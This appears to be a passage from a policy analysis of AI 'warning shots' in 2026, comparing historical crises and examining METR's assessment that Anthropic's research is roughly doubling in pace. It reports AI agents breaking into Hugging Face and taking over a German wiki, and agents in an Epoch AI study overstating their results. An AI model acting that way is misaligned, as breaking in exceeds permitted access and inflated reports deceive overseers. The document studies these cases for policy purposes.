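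| The same kind of fault at Three Mile Island (1979) | A partial meltdown with no immediate deaths | Regulators stopped licensing reactors for about a year and tightened the rules |
| Near-collapse of the hedge fund LTCM (1998) | A threat to the financial system, or proof that banks could rescue their own | Congress exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation in 2000 |
| MERS outbreak in South Korea (2015) | 186 cases and 38 deaths from a known virus | Faster approval of tests, which the country used within weeks of its first case of Covid-19 |

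Warnings could be effective without deaths. Three Mile Island changed nuclear regulation although it killed nobody at the time, and the missile crisis ended without a nuclear explosion. In the effective cases, people could not easily dispute what had happened or what had caused it. The stuck valve of 1977 and the rescue of LTCM could both be read as evidence that the safeguards had worked, and officials or companies accepted that reassuring interpretation. After the LTCM rescue, the law moved the wrong way, partly because American firms feared losing business to London.

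The response to swine flu in 1976 is a difficult case for anyone who wants governments to react faster. Officials acted early on ambiguous evidence, as the evidence dilemma implies they sometimes must, but the alarm proved false. They stopped the vaccination programme after some recipients developed a rare paralysis, and the head of the federal disease agency lost his job. This gave later officials a reason to be wary of acting on unclear warnings.

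The hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis is the closest match to the Trump–Xi channel, and its record suggests modest expectations for what the channel can achieve. The hotline made a war by misunderstanding less likely, but it did not stop the arms race. The Soviet Union went from a few thousand nuclear warheads in 1962 to around 40,000 by the mid-1980s.

These seven events are a small, uneven sample. People remember warnings that changed a law or preceded a disaster and forget the rest, so the table can't show how often warning shots work, though it does suggest what helps them work.

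### The autumn of 2026 as a test

The Hugging Face breach satisfied only part of this. Nobody disputed that OpenAI's agents had broken in, but people could still take the comfortable view that the company had been careless with its tests and had since fixed them. The breach became public on 21 July, and in mid-September Congress was still far from agreement. The large change in public attention came only after Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei had said what they thought such incidents meant.

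That fits the smoke experiment quite well. People who were unsure how to take the summer's incidents looked to those who knew most, most of whom stayed calm in public until September. When several of these experts said they were frightened, it became easier for a senator to say so too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that Coxon was repeating what others had already said in one form or another. If the public had grown used to such warnings, his should have had less effect than the earlier ones. Timing is a simpler explanation, since he wrote just after a summer of real break-ins, but both explanations could be true.

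The pessimists have so far been wrong about attention, but the laws the optimists expected have not passed. Three months is a short time in which to pass a law. Congress took about eight months after the elixir deaths. It took three months after newspapers reported in July 1962 how narrowly the United States had avoided thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, but that bill was already before the Senate. In September there was no federal AI bill of comparable strength. There are now some, and Hashim and colleagues describe the change from vague statements to concrete text as an immensely positive sign. By Kingdon's account, a policy window needs concrete proposals like these, but this one must also stay open until the new Congress can vote.

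People have also become somewhat used to AI incidents, more so inside companies than among voters. OpenAI did not disclose its agents' takeover of a German wiki because it resembled cases the company had already disclosed. Treating each incident as a repeat of the last makes it hard to notice when incidents are getting worse.

### Other reasons for not acting

Governments may have reasons for not slowing AI development, some of them good, that the warning-shot debate leaves out. That debate assumes they hold back because the evidence has not yet alarmed them.

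Competition with China is the reason Trump gives most often, and it is a serious one. If a slowdown let China take the lead, the world might get the same dangers from developers whom American officials can influence even less. Amodei accepts this, so he wants a coordinated slowdown that keeps the American lead. But the argument supports seeking a verifiable agreement, and Trump has mostly treated it as a reason not to intervene. Xi has repeatedly called for keeping AI under human control, most recently at Shenzhen (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). That may be only talk, but someone who really wanted to slow down and feared only China would want to find out whether he means it.

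People who distrust the AI companies draw different conclusions about regulation. Sacks suspects the companies of wanting rules that would shut out newer rivals, and of fearing lawsuits if a model does serious harm. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. They cannot both be right about what the rules would do to Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares some of this distrust, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. He asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Senator Elizabeth Warren concluded from a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and China that it should not. Suspicion of the companies' motives is therefore at least as much a reason to want independent evidence and public rules as a reason to do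 nothing.

The third reason, that the danger is overstated, deserves more respect than many alarmed people gave it. Nobody has died from an AI agent's escape. Hubinger's 10% is one person's opinion, and specialists in a danger tend to rate it higher than good forecasters do. In the toy example from the first section, a president who honestly puts the chance of the danger below 1% is right to refuse the precaution. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has dismissed the risks as overblown and may believe it, although his company sells AI chips. But an argument is missing. Trump said that robots taking over was "not going to happen" without explaining how he knew, and if the loss is extinction rather than a bad year for the economy, his estimate would have to be very low to justify refusing the precaution.

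These reasons call for different remedies. A verified agreement would address the worry about China, but testimony from Anthropic would not. Independent auditors could reduce the distrust if the companies do not choose them. Someone who thinks the danger is overstated should be persuaded only by better evidence about it, and the companies hold the most important piece of that evidence, which is Amodei's first reason for slowing down.

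## How fast AI is speeding up AI research: METR's and Anthropic's readings

Dario Amodei's first reason for wanting to slow down was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. Nearly all the evidence for this is inside the companies. The fullest public account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the non-profit published on 5 November after 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main cause. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Five days after the report was published, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for this kind of acceleration.

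### Why the speed matters

Even if models improve twice as fast, a laboratory trial or a new law takes about as long as before, because AI can't make cells grow or legislatures vote faster. The biology trial with 153 novices took about eight months from start to publication. At double the pace, models would improve as much in that time as they used to in 16 months. AI can also speed up some safety work, such as searching logs for suspicious behaviour.

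Acceleration may also compound, because better models help researchers build still better ones. In the extreme case, called *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems would design and train their own successors without people. Nobody has built such a system. If somebody did, dangerous abilities might appear before anyone had written a test for them.

### The threshold in Anthropic's policy

In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic considers the automated research threshold met in either of two situations. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five.

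The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in the overall capabilities of AI. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automating research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that a continuing trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

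Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective scale, which combines more computing with better algorithms, a doubled year brings an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic clarified in April that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. In July it also specified, as the earlier wording had not, that steady or slowing progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

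Expected acceleration rightly counts, because by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, researchers have already done the work that produced it (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A company that waited for the scores would always be late. But outsiders have more trouble checking a forecast than a score, especially if the company doesn't share its forecasts.

### What Anthropic reported in August

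Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report on 14 August, covering its models up to mid-July. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before. Its best tests of research tasks had become too easy for the models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so it relied partly on leading indicators, which may show a change before benchmark scores do. It said publicly that these suggested an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI had become a key reason the faster trend was continuing.

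METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

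METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, though most researchers working on the question at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet done so in July. The review also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

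Anthropic's public wording was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader told "less than 2" could as easily imagine 1.3. Nobody can measure acceleration precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so the useful information was that Anthropic could not tell which side of the threshold it was on. In May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its biological threshold, it treated the model as if it had.

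METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had surveyed too few staff, with poorly framed questions, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all the work itself.

### How METR reached "about twice as fast"

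METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working on its own assessment from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and examined data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

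The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on how one analyses the data. Across METR's alternative analyses, it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was only 1.4. METR suggested that the gap might arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR therefore warned that, although its overall judgement was about twice as fast, the true figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3.

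Outsiders could not have found the same trend by themselves. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these had finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, one can still argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate.

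METR gave two reasons why the figure might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may be improving faster at those than at other work people need done. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Some evidence counts against the second reason. Epoch AI, which created the original index, found that the best score in the industry had been rising about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so almost all of it falls within a period when the industry was already progressing quickly, though Anthropic may not have been.

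### How METR attributed the cause

METR looked for other causes before attributing the acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. The interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

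By the index figure, progress was 1.9 times its old rate, an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, or about 0.7, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Anthropic's policy doesn't require AI to account for the entire doubling, so this would still satisfy the condition about causes.

This is the weakest part of the assessment. Ruling out computing still leaves other explanations, such as a good new training method, and one such method seems to have recently produced an equally large acceleration. Epoch AI linked the industry's earlier speed-up to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Someone who saw only the 2024 scores might have credited AI with a doubling that people had brought about.

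In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff who used its most capable unreleased model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. They had reported half that gain a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR called the answers very weak evidence, because staff had answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an outside researcher had already doubted a much smaller claim, that an earlier model was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast.

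In METR's favour, it does not seem to have set out to prove something it already believed. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

METR also looked for anything that might soon stop the trend, such as a shortage of data or computing power, and saw no evidence of a serious obstacle in the next 12 months. But it was not confident about this either, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it learned more.

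| | Anthropic's August report | METR's review of that report | METR's own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Up to mid-July | Up to mid-July | Up to October, including unreleased ones |
| Main measures | Leading indicators, tests of research tasks | The private report and other internal data | Benchmark index, computing, staffing, polls, interviews |
| Estimate | "Less than a factor of 2" | 1.97 on one indicator | About 2 (1.9 on the index) |
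| Uncertainty | Privately, plausible that it exceeded 2 | Most researchers leaned towards "not yet crossed" | 1.3 to 3 |
| Inference | Low risk, below the threshold | Low risk, but perhaps over the threshold | AI probably the main cause; could accelerate further |

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove anything that was not public, and METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether the report's conclusions depended on it. The conclusions did depend on the removed material, which includes METR's analysis of possible obstacles and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Readers can examine the index scores, see how the estimate changes with the method, and judge whether the conclusions follow from the remaining figures. But they can't repeat the tests on unreleased models or find out what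 is driving the speed-up.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, accepted that withholding details made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were withheld because they were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

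The safety reason is serious. A detailed explanation of why research has sped up also shows others how to speed it up, so publishing it could worsen the danger it describes. By contrast, publishing the tobacco companies' research would not have helped anyone make cigarettes more harmful. But the commercial reason supports removing the same passages, and Anthropic was two weeks away from listing its shares. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

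Neither reason prevents the company from showing the full report to officials who can keep it confidential. California already receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the report.

He also thinks METR is hinting that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR wrote that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. Publishing it would have let more people join the argument, but might not have settled it. Without it, the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks is ideal.

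### Agents that did poorly at research

Other researchers have tested directly whether AI agents can do research by themselves, with much less impressive results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After running experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

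Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had done the unpublished work then judged the agents' two results and rejected both.

These studies are small, one on a single training method and the other on two questions, so they can't show how often agents would fail across AI research. Even so, it may seem hard to believe that models this weak at research have doubled its pace.

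This is mostly because Epoch AI and Kirgis tested agents working alone, while Anthropic's researchers use AI as an assistant. Staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from this kind of help, and McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Suppose engineering takes 60% of the time on a research project, and choosing ideas and judging results takes the other 40%. If agents make the engineering six times as fast but contribute no ideas, engineering shrinks to 10% of the original project time, and the whole project takes half as long.

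With the same invented numbers, if engineering went 12 times as fast, the project would go only about 2.2 times as fast, so staff could feel 12 times as productive while the company moves about twice as fast. Even instant engineering could not make the project more than 2.5 times as fast, because people would still need 40% of the original time for the other work. The poor results on open-ended research therefore tell us less about whether the pace has already doubled than about how much further it can increase. If agents stay bad at choosing ideas, the acceleration should level off. This limit isn't strict, though, because faster engineering lets researchers try many more ideas, which partly makes up for not knowing which are good.

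The two kinds of evidence also concern different abilities and models. The index rewards well-specified tasks with easily checked answers, which open-ended research lacks. METR's figure includes models newer than the two that failed Epoch AI's test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the research abilities of public models were also becoming harder to measure, so the gap between the findings may close before anyone can measure it well.

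One of Epoch AI's findings counts against the higher estimates. If agents overstate their achievements, people who rely on their reports may overestimate how much the agents help. This is a reason to distrust the staff polls, but it matters much less for the benchmark scores, which don't depend on agents' reports.

### The declaration of 10 November

Anthropic announced in a document for investors that it had met the threshold. In its first share prospectus, filed on 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and in an amended version it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met. It gave its expectations for future models and its overall pace as the grounds, not anything it had seen its current models do. Two days later, Zinner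 looked for a separate announcement on the company's news and policy pages and found none.

The day before, Anthropic had written that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, based on her colleagues' report and the policy, that the company had already crossed the threshold.

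Anthropic based its decision on the acceleration it expects from future models, so it did not have to decide whether 1.9 counts as 2. This also made the decision almost impossible to check, because the company has not said which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. It also removed the forecasts, among other things, from METR's report.

In the policy, Anthropic promises that at this threshold it will do ambitious security research, keep records of all critical development work, use AI systems to search those records for threats from people and other AI systems, and systematically check how its models behave. It must also report on its progress, but the policy does not require it to stop or slow down. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, before the declaration. Protection against state hackers is still only a recommendation for the whole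 industry.

Two stronger duties apply only to a *model* that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic has not identified one. If a Risk Report covers such a model and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must assess the full version. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Clear evidence about competitors will be hard to get while every company keeps its rate of progress secret.

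Anthropic announced on 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay on pacing, that it had moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. But techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had told investors on 26 October that it had recently put off such a run for more than a month, so it made that decision before it declared the threshold met. The same critic notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can verify the new one.

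Under the newer measure, a trial rule, Anthropic waits until 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art before using it to help build more capable ones. Work on safety and security is exempt. Researchers can use the previous model in the meantime, so they only go without the latest improvements for two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at every leading company. That would restrict research much more, because Anthropic finished three unreleased models in about four months. At that pace, its researchers would often have to work with a model that was two versions old.

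Smaller research projects are continuing, and Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and related work, on top of dozens it has already moved, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company says it will delay the training run again if Anthropic itself judges in January that its safeguards are not good enough.
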